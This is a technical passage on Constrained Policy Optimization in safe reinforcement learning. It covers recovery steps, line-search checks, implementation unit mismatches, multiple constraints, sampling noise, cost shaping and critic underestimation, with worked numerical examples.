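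Achiam and colleagues write that the multipliers CPO recomputes at each update "exactly enforce constraints", which is true only of the linearized problem. Their comparison also leaves out that a multiplier carried over between updates, as in Lagrangian methods, can correct a constant prediction error. Suppose that every update raises the true cost by 0.5 more than the linear prediction. CPO measures an excess of 0.5, takes a step predicted to remove it, and ends up 0.5 over the limit again. A Lagrangian multiplier keeps growing as long as the violation lasts, so it can eventually remove the error. In his thesis, Achiam calls the comparison between the two approaches complicated, and he later turns to Lagrangian methods with better rules for adjusting the multiplier.

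Fresh multipliers are affordable only because of the linearization. Zhang and colleagues solve the update over all possible policies instead of over network parameters, and obtain

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z_{\lambda,\nu}(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $Z_{\lambda,\nu}(s)$ makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The two prices have the same roles as in CPO, but finding them exactly would require computing $Z$ in every sampled state, often as an integral over a space of many action dimensions. Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical. They choose a fixed $\lambda$ by trial runs and carry $\nu$ over from one update to the next, as a Lagrangian method does. A network then learns to imitate $\pi^*$ using ordinary gradients, which avoids both the Fisher matrix and the errors of the linear and quadratic approximations, but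 gives up the freshly computed price.

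## What happens when no step satisfies the cost limit

In the worked example, no step in the trust region could meet the limit once the excess $c$ rose above about 0.283. A policy can end up that far over its limit in several ways. A network with random initial weights may start there, because its weights don't yet reflect the cost. During training, an update can satisfy the cost surrogate and still exceed the true limit, as the cart's did at the two gates. A violation can also go undetected until the next batch of data because the estimates are noisy.

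### The feasibility test and the recovery step

CPO needs a special step only when the excess is too large for one update to remove. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every step inside the trust region satisfies

$$-b^Tx\;\le\;\sqrt{b^TH^{-1}b}\,\sqrt{x^THx}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\delta s},$$

so $\sqrt{2\delta s}$ is the largest predicted fall in cost. If $c$ is positive and $c^2/s>2\delta$, the excess is larger than this and the limit is out of reach.

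Both inequalities become equalities for exactly one step, which follows $-H^{-1}b$ to the edge of the trust region:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

The recovery step is the TRPO step with $-b$ in place of $g$, so it lowers the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows.

Achiam and colleagues justify this choice as the limit of the ordinary step when the feasible part of the trust region shrinks to nothing. As $c$ approaches $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, the divergence left for improving reward, $\tilde\delta$, falls to zero. Only the move straight to the boundary, $-(c/s)H^{-1}b$, remains, which becomes the recovery step. In the worked example, the ordinary step is $(-0.059,-0.191)$ at $c=0.25$ and $(-0.120,-0.160)$ at $c=0.28$, and it approaches $(-0.141,-0.141)$ as $c$ approaches $0.283$.

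The update therefore doesn't jump when CPO switches formulas. This continuity is a reason to ignore reward near the switching point, but not as far from the limit as $c=3$, where CPO still takes the same step as at $c=0.3$.

### A recovery step in numbers

Take $H$ as the identity, $b=(1,1)$, $\delta=0.02$ and $c=0.3$. Then $s=2$ and $c^2/s=0.045$, which is more than $2\delta=0.04$, so the limit is out of reach. The recovery step is

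$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.141\\-0.141\end{pmatrix}.$$

It lowers the predicted cost by 0.283, which reduces the excess from 0.3 to 0.017.

The reward gradient does not appear in the formula. With $g=(1,0)$, the step lowers the predicted return by 0.141. If $g$ were ten times as large, CPO would take the same step, and it would lower the predicted return ten times as much. If the gradients stayed the same, the next update would be the ordinary step $(0.133,-0.150)$, which removes the remaining excess and regains most of the lost return.

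A recovery step can sometimes lower cost without reducing reward. The step $(0,-0.2)$ lowers the predicted cost by 0.2, or 71 per cent of the maximum reduction, and leaves the predicted return unchanged. Where possible, the recovery update in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) minimizes cost among the changes that do not reduce reward. Agnihotri also includes the reward gradient in ACPO's recovery step.

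*SB-TRPO* (2025) instead requires a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the largest possible cost reduction and maximizes reward subject to that. With $\beta=0.5$, the example's step would be $(0.052,-0.193)$, which raises the predicted return while lowering the cost by 0.141. A smaller $\beta$ slows the return to the limit. The method is meant for cost limits of zero, where CPO often produced policies with low cost but poor reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses one of two recovery updates, depending on which of its constraints cannot be satisfied.

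### The backtracking line search

CPO applies a line search like TRPO's to both kinds of step. In recovery mode, the search cannot require candidates to meet the cost limit, because even the full step is not expected to meet it.

OmniSafe's code tries up to 20 candidates, starting with the full step and shrinking it by a factor of 0.8 each time. Each candidate must pass these checks on the current batch:

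| Current policy | Reward surrogate | Cost surrogate | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the limit | Must not fall | May rise by at most $-c$ | At most $\delta$ |
| Over the limit, limit within reach | No check | Must not rise | At most $\delta$ |
| Over the limit, limit out of reach | No check | Must not rise | At most $\delta$ |

The reward check is off whenever the policy is over its limit, because even the ordinary step may then have to reduce reward, as it did at $c=0.25$. The cost check is weak then, because a shortened step passes if the sampled cost surrogate does not rise, even if the policy remains far over the limit.

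OmniSafe's last candidate is 1.4 per cent of the full step. If it fails too, OmniSafe restores the old parameters and collects the next batch with the same policy. FSRL makes the same checks on up to 10 candidates but does not restore the old parameters. If every candidate fails, FSRL keeps the last one, which is 13 per cent of the proposed step, even though the resulting policy may raise the cost or lie outside the trust region.

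OmniSafe's code also appears to mix units. It computes $c$ as an episode's total cost minus the limit, but averages the cost advantages over time steps without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this makes $s$ 10,000 times too small. In the worked example, the code would place the cost boundary inside the trust region only for $c$ between about −0.0028 and 0.0028, instead of −0.28 and 0.28. Outside that range, it would take a plain TRPO step when the policy is under the limit and a recovery step when it is over.

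The same mismatch weakens the line search. A policy with a slack of 5 could raise its average cost advantage by 5 per step, which corresponds to a rise of about 500 in the discounted total. FSRL's code also omits the factor and divides the advantages by their standard deviation.

### Alternation near the limit

A correct implementation can also alternate between reward steps and recovery steps. When the cost limit binds, a reward step targets a predicted cost exactly at the limit, so even a small underestimate leaves the policy over it. If the excess is below $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, the next reward step can correct it while still optimizing for reward. If it is larger, CPO takes a recovery step, and the next reward step may push the policy over the limit again.

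In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) tested how much of CPO's behaviour comes from this alternation. They compared CPO with BACKTRACK, a baseline that alternates between reward steps and recovery steps without ever solving the constrained problem. They trained both methods for 20 million time steps on each of 12 Safety Gym tasks. During training, CPO had a smaller share of unsafe policies than BACKTRACK on nine tasks, a larger share on one and an equal share on two. On the eight tasks with the simpler Point and Car robots, the share averaged 55 per cent for CPO and 68 per cent for BACKTRACK. But BACKTRACK's final policy earned more reward than CPO's on nine of the 12 tasks.

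Sikchi and colleagues conclude that CPO relies mostly on recovery for its safety. Their results are consistent with recovery playing a large role, but CPO's lower share of unsafe policies suggests that the constrained step also helps.

One remedy is to continue recovery until the cost is some margin below the limit. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* returns to ordinary updates only after the cost falls below a second, lower threshold, and *Embedding Safety into RL* also allows a recovery threshold below the limit. This should reduce switching between recovery and ordinary updates, but each recovery phase lasts longer and delays progress on reward.

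### Starting far over the limit

Each recovery step lowers the predicted cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, so a badly infeasible policy needs many of them. If the worked example started at $c=5$ and its gradients never changed, CPO would take 17 recovery steps before an ordinary step could reach the limit. With batches of 50,000 time steps, it would collect 850,000 time steps of experience from policies that exceed the limit, and the predicted return would fall by 2.4. Doubling the predicted cost reduction per step requires a radius $\delta$ four times as large, which makes the approximations less accurate.

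CPO does not guarantee that recovery will succeed, either. Proposition 2 does not apply here because it assumes that the new policy satisfies the surrogate constraint, and no policy in the trust region is predicted to do so. The cost gradient can also be zero. Suppose a robot arm stays over the walkway in every state it visits, and no single action gets it clear. Every action then has the same cost, so all cost advantages are zero and $b=0$. The data therefore provide no direction for recovery, even though the arm is as far over its limit as possible.

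A very small gradient causes a different problem. The step's KL divergence is always $\delta$ in the quadratic approximation, so the formula still moves the policy to the edge of the trust region, even though the direction may be mostly noise.

Sikchi and colleagues found that training on cost alone did not produce a safe policy on the PointGoal2 task. If minimizing cost alone fails, replacing the recovery step with another way of balancing reward and cost is unlikely to help.

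Many runs begin with a random policy that violates the limit, so training starts with a recovery phase. Sikchi and colleagues avoid this phase by first training a safe policy on cost alone, and they suggest a simple hand-designed controller as an alternative. The controller is safer for a robot arm on a real factory floor, because training on cost alone would begin with the same unsafe random movements.

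### Several limits at once

When several limits are violated, the step that reduces one cost fastest may increase another. The simplest way to extend CPO's recovery to this case is to choose one violated limit at a time and take the recovery step for it.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, proposed combining all the limits in one update, which they call gradient integration. With $b_i$, $c_i$ and $s_i$ for the $i$-th cost, it finds the shortest step, measured by $H$, that satisfies every adjusted constraint:

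$$\min_x\;\tfrac12x^THx\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_i^Tx+\tilde c_i\le0\;\text{ for all }i,\qquad \tilde c_i=\min\big(\sqrt{2\delta s_i},\;c_i+\zeta\big).$$

Here $\zeta$ is a small safety margin. If a cost is too far over its limit, the minimum replaces its excess with the largest decrease the trust region allows. This moves the constraint's boundary inwards until it touches the trust region. Without this truncation, a cost with a larger gradient could dominate the update. If a cost is more than $\zeta$ below its limit, its $\tilde c_i$ is negative, so the cost may rise but must stay at least $\zeta$ below the limit. If the solution lies outside the trust region, the algorithm shrinks it to the edge.

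When there is only one cost and no allowed step can meet its limit, this rule gives CPO's recovery step. Suppose the worked example also has a second cost, with gradient $(1,-1)$ and an excess too large to remove in one step. The shortest step that satisfies both adjusted constraints is $(-0.283,0)$, which shrinks to $(-0.2,0)$. Each predicted cost then falls by 0.2 per update, or 0.4 over two updates. Alternating between the costs would lower each by only 0.283 over two updates.

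The advantage can be larger when reducing one cost raises another. Kim and colleagues give a toy problem with the limits $x_1\ge0$ and $x_1\le2x_2$, starting from $(-2.5,-3)$, which violates both. With $\zeta$ near zero, gradient integration followed by an ordinary step reaches the feasible region in four updates. Handling one limit at a time with full-length steps takes eight updates, because reducing the second violation pushes $x_1$ below zero again.

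### What Kim and colleagues prove and measure

Kim and colleagues prove that gradient integration satisfies every limit after finitely many updates if the trust region is small enough. They assume that each cost is convex in the policy's parameters and has a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, that the eigenvalues of $H$ stay above a positive constant, and that some policy meets every limit by a margin greater than $\zeta$.

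They defend convexity as a common assumption in multi-task learning research, but the cost return of a neural network policy is generally not convex in the network's weights. The proof needs convexity even to show that the quadratic program has a solution. Without it, two violated limits can conflict completely, like the earlier pair that required one parameter to both rise and fall.

When two cost gradients point in nearly opposite directions, a step can still lower both costs, but progress is very slow. If the gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0.1)$ and both limits are out of reach, the shortest step that satisfies both adjusted constraints is about 20 times longer than the trust region allows. Once shrunk to fit the trust region, the step lowers each cost by about 0.01, compared with about 0.2 for a recovery step on that cost alone.

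The condition on the radius is also strict. The proof requires $\sqrt{2\delta s_i}\le\zeta$ wherever one update can reach the tightened limit $d_i-\zeta$, so that the policy already meets the original limit before that update. In the worked example, the margin must be at least 0.283. Kim and colleagues write that the largest permitted radius is proportional to $\zeta$, but under their proof it is proportional to $\zeta^2$ when this condition is binding. They also concede that they cannot prove a shorter worst-case time than for the one-at-a-time rule.

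The main experiments trained two four-legged robots and one two-legged robot in simulation to follow velocity commands, with limits on body angle, height and the timing of foot contacts. Over five runs per method, the full algorithm needed on average 1.93 times fewer steps than the next best method to satisfy all three limits. The algorithm also uses a different kind of cost critic, so this figure does not measure the effect of gradient integration alone. In a direct comparison that isolated this effect, gradient integration reached feasibility faster than the one-at-a-time rule and had steadier training curves.

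The computation grows with the square of the number of limits. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, add that such quadratic programs become numerically fragile when gradients are nearly parallel. Their method builds coordinates for the problem using one representative direction for each group of nearly parallel gradients, but it still enforces all the limits that could bind. Its recovery step aims to lower the costs that exceed their limits while keeping the others within theirs, which it can ensure only in the linearized problem. In tests with narrow feasible regions, LOCU met every limit and lost about 21 per cent of return, while the competing methods lost 26 to 49 per cent. In tests with strongly interacting limits, LOCU again met every limit and lost about 21 per cent, while the competing methods lost 13 to 32 per cent. The competing methods frequently violated their limits.

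## Sampling and approximation errors in the step

A policy can also exceed its limit when a suitable step exists, because the computed step differs from the exact CPO update. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* lists three sources of error: sampled trajectories, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inverse of the Fisher matrix. The surrogate adds further error because it uses the old policy's states.

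### Curvature in the cost surrogate

The cost surrogate is linear in the new action probabilities, but those probabilities are nonlinear functions of a network's parameters. Suppose the two-gate cart's passing probability is $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a parameter, as is common in a network's output layer. At $p=0.1$, raising $\theta$ by $x$ raises $p$ by about $0.09x$, so the linear model of the cost return is $0.99+1.782x$. With a limit of 3, the model allows $x$ up to $1.13$.

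| Step | New passing probability | Linear model | Surrogate | True cost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full step | 0.256 | 3.00 | 4.07 | 6.46 |
| After shrinking twice by a factor of 0.8 | 0.186 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 3.43 |

The probability rises faster than its tangent line, so the full step violates the surrogate constraint. The line search rejects this step and the next candidate, then accepts the one in the second row. The remaining excess of 0.43 comes from error in the surrogate itself. Curvature can also make a step smaller than necessary. If the cart starts above $p=0.5$, the curve flattens and the linear model overestimates the rise in cost.

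### The shape of the trust region

The quadratic model of the KL divergence has a similar error. For the cart's full step, it predicts a divergence of 0.057 at each gate, but the actual divergence is 0.098. A step that should end at the edge of the trust region can therefore end outside it.

The Fisher matrix $H$ in that model is also an estimate. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained TRPO with batches of 2,048 time steps and computed $H$ from a tenth of each batch, or about 205 states. OmniSafe also computes $H$ from only every $n$-th state. Achiam and colleagues' humanoid controller had about 9,000 parameters and 10 action dimensions. For a controller of that size, an $H$ estimated from 205 states has rank at most 2,060. The estimated divergence is flat in the remaining directions, where only the damping term limits the step.

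Stopping the conjugate gradient method early adds an error that affects the cost directly. Let $u$ and $w$ be the computed approximations to $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. When the cost limit binds, substituting them into the formula for the step gives

$$c+b^Tx=\frac{b^Tu-g^Tw}{\lambda}.$$

When the inverses are exact, both products equal $r$ and the predicted cost equals the limit, but the products generally differ when the inverses are approximate. For example, if $H$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, $g=(0,1)$, $b=(1,1)$, $c=-0.05$ and $\delta=0.02$, and the computation stops after one correction, then $u=(0,1)$, $w\approx(0.667,0.667)$, and the step is about $(-0.055,0.184)$. This step raises the predicted cost by 0.130, although the limit allows an increase of only 0.05. A second correction would remove the error here, but the usual ten corrections leave some error in a large network.

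### Noise in the measured cost

The number $c$ comes from the average cost of the episodes in the batch. As an invented example, suppose a batch has 30 episodes, the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, and the limit is 25. The standard error of the average is then

$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{30}}\approx7.3.$$

Suppose the only error is in the batch's estimate of the current policy's cost, and each update moves the policy to the point where its estimated cost equals the limit of 25. If the batch underestimates the current cost by 7, the new policy's true cost is 32. Overestimates and underestimates are about equally likely, so about half of the updates produce a policy over the limit. About one update in six exceeds it by more than 7.3. Most of the excess shows up in the next batch's estimate, but that estimate has a new sampling error.

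Skewed costs make violations more frequent. A standard deviation of 40 around a mean of 25 implies that most episodes have low costs and a few have very high costs. A batch that misses the high-cost episodes understates the cost, and this happens in slightly more than half of all batches.

The number of episodes matters more here than the number of time steps. Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 time steps per update for their humanoid, but its episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so each estimate of $c$ used about 50 episodes. A batch of 2,048 time steps would hold only two such episodes. With the invented standard deviation of 40, the standard error would be 28, larger than the limit.

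### Noise in the gradients

Errors in $b$ need not cancel over many updates, because CPO uses the same noisy gradient to choose its step. Suppose the earlier worked example has a third parameter that affects neither reward nor cost, so that $g=(1,0,0)$ and the true cost gradient is $(1,1,0)$. As before, $H$ is the identity, $c=-0.05$ and $\delta=0.02$. If chance makes the third entry of the estimated cost gradient 1 instead of 0, CPO's step is about $(0.178,-0.064,-0.064)$. The predicted rise in cost is 0.05 with the estimated gradient, the most the limit allows, but 0.114 with the true gradient.

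If chance makes the third entry $-1$ instead, CPO moves the third parameter the other way and the true rise is again 0.114. Either way, the program counts a cost saving of 0.064 that does not exist. More generally, let $e$ be the error in $b$. If $e$ averages to zero and has no correlation with the error in $g$, and if the prices $\lambda$ and $\nu$ stay fixed, the average false saving is

$$\frac{\nu}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^TH^{-1}e\big],$$

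which is never negative. It adds up over all the network's parameters, so many small errors can matter as much as one large one.

The same noise inflates $s=b^TH^{-1}b$, which CPO uses to decide whether a step within the trust region can meet the limit. In the three-parameter example, $s$ is 2 but its estimate is 3. At an excess of $c=0.3$, CPO would therefore take an ordinary step that it predicts will remove the whole excess. That step would actually reduce the excess by 0.159, whereas a recovery step with the correct gradient would reduce it by 0.283.

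Achiam and colleagues computed advantages by adding up the value network's prediction errors over later time steps, with a decay factor that reduces the weight of more distant errors. In the tasks with complex robots, a factor of 1 for the cost advantages led to large overestimates of the size of $b$, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. They settled on 0.5 after a search, and 0.92 worked nearly as well.

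### What the line search can detect

The line search checks the actual surrogates and divergence, but only on the batch used to compute the step. OmniSafe's code passes the same states, actions and advantage estimates to both the gradient calculation and the line search.

| Source of error | Can the line search detect it? |
|---|---|
| Curvature in the cost surrogate | Yes |
| Quadratic model of the KL divergence | Yes, on the sampled states |
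| Errors in the Fisher matrix and its inverse | Only if the sampled cost or divergence becomes too high |
| Noise in $c$ | No |
| Noise in $g$ and $b$ | No |
| Change in the states that the policy visits | No |

In the three-parameter example, the sampled cost surrogate contains the same spurious third entry as the gradient, so the search finds a rise of 0.05 and accepts the full step. A second batch from the old policy would have independent noise and could reveal the false reduction in cost, but it would require more data. It would still contain no information about states that only the new policy reaches.

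Classical trust-region methods use a stronger check. Zhao, Li and Wen (2019), in *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization*, apply it to reinforcement learning by comparing the actual gain in return with the predicted gain:

$$\frac{J(\pi')-J(\pi_k)}{L_{\pi_k}(\pi')-L_{\pi_k}(\pi_k)}.$$

The method rejects the candidate if this ratio is too low, and it enlarges or shrinks the trust region according to the result, whereas TRPO and CPO keep the radius fixed. To allow for noise, the method adds the measured standard deviation of the return to the predicted gain.

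A designer could compute the same ratio for cost, but measuring the candidate's true cost requires running it. This only takes time in a simulator, while on a real factory floor the test itself could violate the cost constraint. CPO's next batch provides this measurement anyway, but CPO does not use it to undo the update or adjust the radius.

### Measurements in deep networks

Of the approximations above, the trust region holds up best in experiments. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, trained a simulated humanoid using TRPO with a radius of 0.07. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within the radius, with similar results on held-out states and actions. The limit controlled individual actions less well, as the largest ratio between new and old action probabilities exceeded the range that PPO, a simpler relative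 of TRPO, tries to enforce by clipping.

Gradient estimates are much less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues compared estimates from about 2,000 time steps, the usual batch size for these methods, with a reference gradient from ten million. The estimates were only weakly correlated with the reference, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. They were less accurate later in training and on harder tasks. The steps computed from these gradients were also poorly correlated with their reference, yet the agents kept improving.

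Ilyas and colleagues also compared the reward surrogate with the true return along the update direction and found that they agreed fairly well early in training. Later, with batches of ordinary size, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the return much more closely, which suggests that sampling noise caused most of the mismatch. PPO's update direction could still lower the return with that much data.

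A later study suggests that the link between gradient quality and learning is even weaker. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) also used a ten-million-sample reference, and found that the better-performing configurations on a simulated reaching task had less accurate gradients. One explanation it offers is that noise can help training escape shallow local optima.

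This tolerance for noise is less reassuring when there is a cost limit. Later updates can make up for lost progress on reward, but they cannot undo a robot's collision with a person. These measurements also concern reward, and costs in safety tasks are often rarer events, so cost gradients may well be noisier. However, Achiam and colleagues' batches were 25 to 50 times larger than the usual 2,000 time steps, so the worst figures probably overstate the noise in their experiments.

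Engstrom and colleagues found that details such as reward scaling and network initialization changed final rewards more than the choice between TRPO and PPO did, so comparisons between methods can mislead if these details differ. In CPO, rescaling the costs but not the limit also creates a unit mismatch like the one in OmniSafe's code.

### Discounted and undiscounted costs

CPO's theory limits a discounted cost over an infinite horizon, but benchmarks usually limit the plain total over an episode. Ray and colleagues allow either definition in their general formulation, along with a long-run average. The choice matters because no fixed conversion exists between discounted and undiscounted costs. Suppose an episode of 1,000 steps contains 25 steps with a cost of 1, and $\gamma=0.99$:

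| When the costs occur | Undiscounted cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| Spread evenly | 25 | About 2.5 |
| Last 25 steps | 25 | 0.001 |

A policy can thus reduce its discounted cost almost to zero by postponing violations, without reducing the episode total at all.

OmniSafe mixes the two definitions, computing $c$ from undiscounted episode totals and $b$ from cost advantages. With the usual discounted advantages, if an action causes 25 units of cost 500 steps later, that cost adds only about 0.16 to the action's cost advantage. OmniSafe also weights all sampled time steps equally, whereas the theory weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The resulting $b$ is the gradient of neither the discounted cost nor the episode total.

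The size of the mismatch depends on episode length. In Achiam and colleagues' task where a point robot collects apples, episodes last 15 steps and the last step has a weight of 0.93 at $\gamma=0.995$. In their humanoid task, the last of 1,000 steps has a weight of 0.007.

Time limits cause a further error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses the difference between an episode that truly ends and one that a time limit cuts off. If a program treats a cut-off as a true end, it sets all later value to zero and corrupts the training targets near the cut-off. For an arm that stays over the walkway permanently, the discounted future cost at $\gamma=0.99$ is 100. Ten steps before a cut-off, a program with this error would estimate that cost as 9.6.

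If the designer cares only about the total cost within the episode, the episode truly ends at the cut-off. The expected remaining cost then depends on how many steps are left, and a value network that receives only the arm's position cannot represent this dependence.

### Safety margins and cost shaping

The main remedy for all these errors is to aim below the limit. With the invented standard error of 7.3 and roughly normal errors, a margin of $1.645\times7.3\approx12$ would keep a policy under its limit after about 95 per cent of updates, so CPO would aim for a cost of 13 instead of 25. Running four times as many episodes would halve the standard error and reduce the margin to 6. These margins allow only for the noise in $c$, so false savings and curvature would require larger ones.

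Achiam and colleagues build a margin into the cost function, a technique they call cost shaping. They replace the cost with

$$C^+(s,a,s')=C(s,a,s')+\Delta(s,a,s'),\qquad\Delta\ge0.$$

The added term cannot be negative, so any policy whose shaped cost return is at most $d$ also meets the original limit. The margin is the discounted sum of $\Delta$ along the trajectory.

In their experiments, the cost was 1 in each unsafe state, and $\Delta$ was the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next $T$ steps, as predicted by a small neural network retrained at every update. The horizon $T$ was 5 steps for the point robot's circle task and 20 for the ant and humanoid robots. They left shaping out of the point robot's apple task because its episodes were so short.

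In an invented example, the robot arm spends 3 per cent of its discounted time over the walkway, which gives a cost return of 6 at $\gamma=0.995$. If the predicted probability averages 0.02 over the states it visits, shaping adds 4, so the shaped cost return reaches a limit of 10 when the true cost return is only 6. Shaping also signals the danger earlier, because the cost starts to rise as the arm approaches the walkway instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the edge.

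Achiam and colleagues trained CPO with and without shaping and compared the true cost returns. CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping, and adding shaping removed nearly all of the remaining violation. Their main learning curves show the shaped cost wherever they used shaping, so when those curves sit almost exactly on the limit, the true cost is lower.

Shaping gives the designer little direct control over the size of the margin. If the network predicts an isolated violation with certainty at each of the 20 steps before it, shaping adds almost 20 to the cost, compared with 1 for the violation itself. In the ant's apple-collecting task, where the limit was 0.2, Achiam and colleagues multiplied the added term by 0.01. The margin also depends on the network's accuracy. If the current policy's data contain no violations, the network learns to predict probabilities near zero, and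 the margin nearly vanishes even if a small change in behaviour would be dangerous.

### What a margin costs in reward

Within one update, a small margin reduces the predicted gain by roughly $\nu$ per unit of margin. In the original two-parameter example, a margin that uses up the whole slack of 0.05 reduces the predicted gain by about 14 per cent. If the limit does not bind, $\nu$ is zero and a small margin does not reduce the predicted gain.

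The loss in the final policy can be larger. The arm described at the start, which can work slowly or fast, earns a return of 2 under a cost limit of 1. If it aims for a cost of 0.5, it can work fast in only a quarter of its runs, and its return falls to 1.5. A margin of 12 on a limit of 25 is also about half the limit, so a designer who can run only 30 episodes per update could lose about a quarter of the return in a similar task.

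## Errors in the learned cost estimates

A safety margin also has to cover errors in the cost critic, the neural network that predicts future cost from a state. An error in the critic can persist for many updates and bias each of them in the same direction, whereas sampling noise changes with every batch.

### Where the critic enters the update

CPO measures the excess $c$ directly from recorded costs. The critic's predictions, $\hat V_C$, affect only the cost advantages, which are used to estimate the cost gradient $b$ and so the predicted excess after a step $x$, $c+b^Tx$. If the critic is too low by the same amount in every state, the cost advantages of all actions in a state shift equally, and on average this shift cancels out of $b$. Critic errors can distort $b$ when they differ between the states that different actions lead to.

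In the two-gate example, the expected cost from the second gate is 10 when the passing probability is 0.1 and $\gamma=0.99$. Suppose the critic predicts 5 there and is correct everywhere else. If CPO computes each cost advantage from one recorded step and the critic's next prediction, going through the first gate appears to add 4.95 to the expected cost instead of 9.9. With a limit of 3, CPO would then raise the passing probability to 0.235 instead of 0.2015, and the true cost return would be 5.48 instead of 4.02. A critic that was 5 too low in every state would produce the same update as a correct one.

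*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which proposes a method for learning from a fixed dataset, notes that a reward critic's estimates can be wrong as long as they rank the actions correctly. The method's cost critic must also get the overall level of cost right, because its estimate is compared with the cost budget. CPO avoids this problem by measuring $c$, but it still needs more than a correct ranking, because $b$ depends on the size of the cost differences between actions.

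### Generalized advantage estimation for costs

Achiam and colleagues compute cost advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes recorded costs with the critic's predictions. It adds up the critic's prediction errors $\Delta_t$ over later time steps:

$$\hat A_C(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\kappa)^l\,\Delta_{t+l},\qquad \Delta_t=C_t+\gamma\hat V_C(s_{t+1})-\hat V_C(s_t).$$

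The parameter $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Most papers call it $\lambda$, but here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier on the trust region. At $\kappa=0$, the estimate uses one recorded cost and the critic's prediction for the next state, so it has little noise but is subject to the critic's errors. At $\kappa=1$, the predictions for later states cancel, which leaves the recorded discounted cost from time $t$ onward minus $\hat V_C(s_t)$. The critic's errors no longer bias $b$, but the estimate includes all the random variation in the rest of the episode.

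For values in between, let $e(s)=\hat V_C(s)-V_C(s)$ be the critic's error in state $s$. These errors change the estimate by

$$-e(s_t)+\gamma(1-\kappa)\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\kappa)^l\,e(s_{t+l+1}).$$

The first term is the same for every action in state $s_t$, so it drops out of $b$ on average. The sum over later states remains unless $\kappa=1$. In the cart example, the true cost return after the update is 5.48 at $\kappa=0$, 4.62 at $\kappa=0.5$ and 4.02 at $\kappa=1$.

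The table uses $\gamma=0.995$, as in CPO's experiments.

| $\kappa$ | Weight of a prediction error 10 steps later | Weight of a prediction error 100 steps later | Weight of the critic's error in the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0009 | Practically 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0 |

### An overestimated cost gradient

Achiam and colleagues used $\kappa=0.95$ for reward. For cost, they used $\kappa=0.5$ on the ant and humanoid robots because $\kappa=1$ caused the overestimates of $b$ described earlier. The cost setting made no difference for the point robot, so they left it at 1.

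Noise is a likely cause because it inflates the estimated size of $b$. Episodes lasted 500 or 1,000 steps for the two larger robots and at most 65 for the point robot, so with $\kappa=1$ the estimates for the larger robots contained far more chance variation.

Overestimating the length of the cost gradient $b$ makes CPO too cautious below the cost limit and less safe above it. If the estimate is twice the true length, CPO allows a policy under the limit only half the increase in cost that it should. Above the limit, the same error makes recovery look easier than it is. In the two-parameter example with an excess of 0.10, doubling $b$ gives the step $(0.114,-0.164)$, which CPO predicts will remove the whole excess but which removes only half. Errors in the direction of $b$ add the false savings described earlier.

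Lowering $\kappa$ to 0.5 reduces the noise but increases the dependence on the critic, so it is a good choice only if the critic is reasonably accurate.

### Measured underestimation

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the critic's cost estimates in various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They tested CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, which sets the multiplier from the size of the violation, its accumulated sum and its recent change. In both methods, the estimates were consistently and substantially too low during training across several simulated tasks.

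A designer can do part of this check with an ordinary batch, without running extra episodes. The identity behind CPO's bounds holds for any function of the state, including an inaccurate critic, so the designer can estimate the critic's average error in the starting states from its average prediction error per step. If the prediction errors average 0.05 per step at $\gamma=0.99$, the critic's estimates for the starting states are 5 too low on average. This does not measure the critic's errors in particular later states.

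Gao and colleagues explain the underestimation by the effect of minimizing over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a}\hat Q_C(s,a)\big]\le\min_{a}Q_C(s,a)$$

when the errors average to zero. Q-learning, which learns action values by always assuming the best next action, would use such a minimum in its training targets when it tries to reduce cost. Each state then inherits the underestimates of the states that follow it.

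For methods with a separate policy network, Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3, which uses a deterministic policy. The policy moves towards actions with low estimated cost, and these tend to be actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The argument assumes that the critic does not, on average, overestimate cost for the policy that the true costs would have produced, which holds if its errors average to zero.

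### Whether the argument applies to CPO

CPO trains its critic on data from the current policy to predict the cost from a state under that policy. No training target contains a minimum over actions. If the policy chooses a high-cost action, the recorded costs include that action's cost. With enough data and a full fit, the critic should not systematically overestimate or underestimate the cost.

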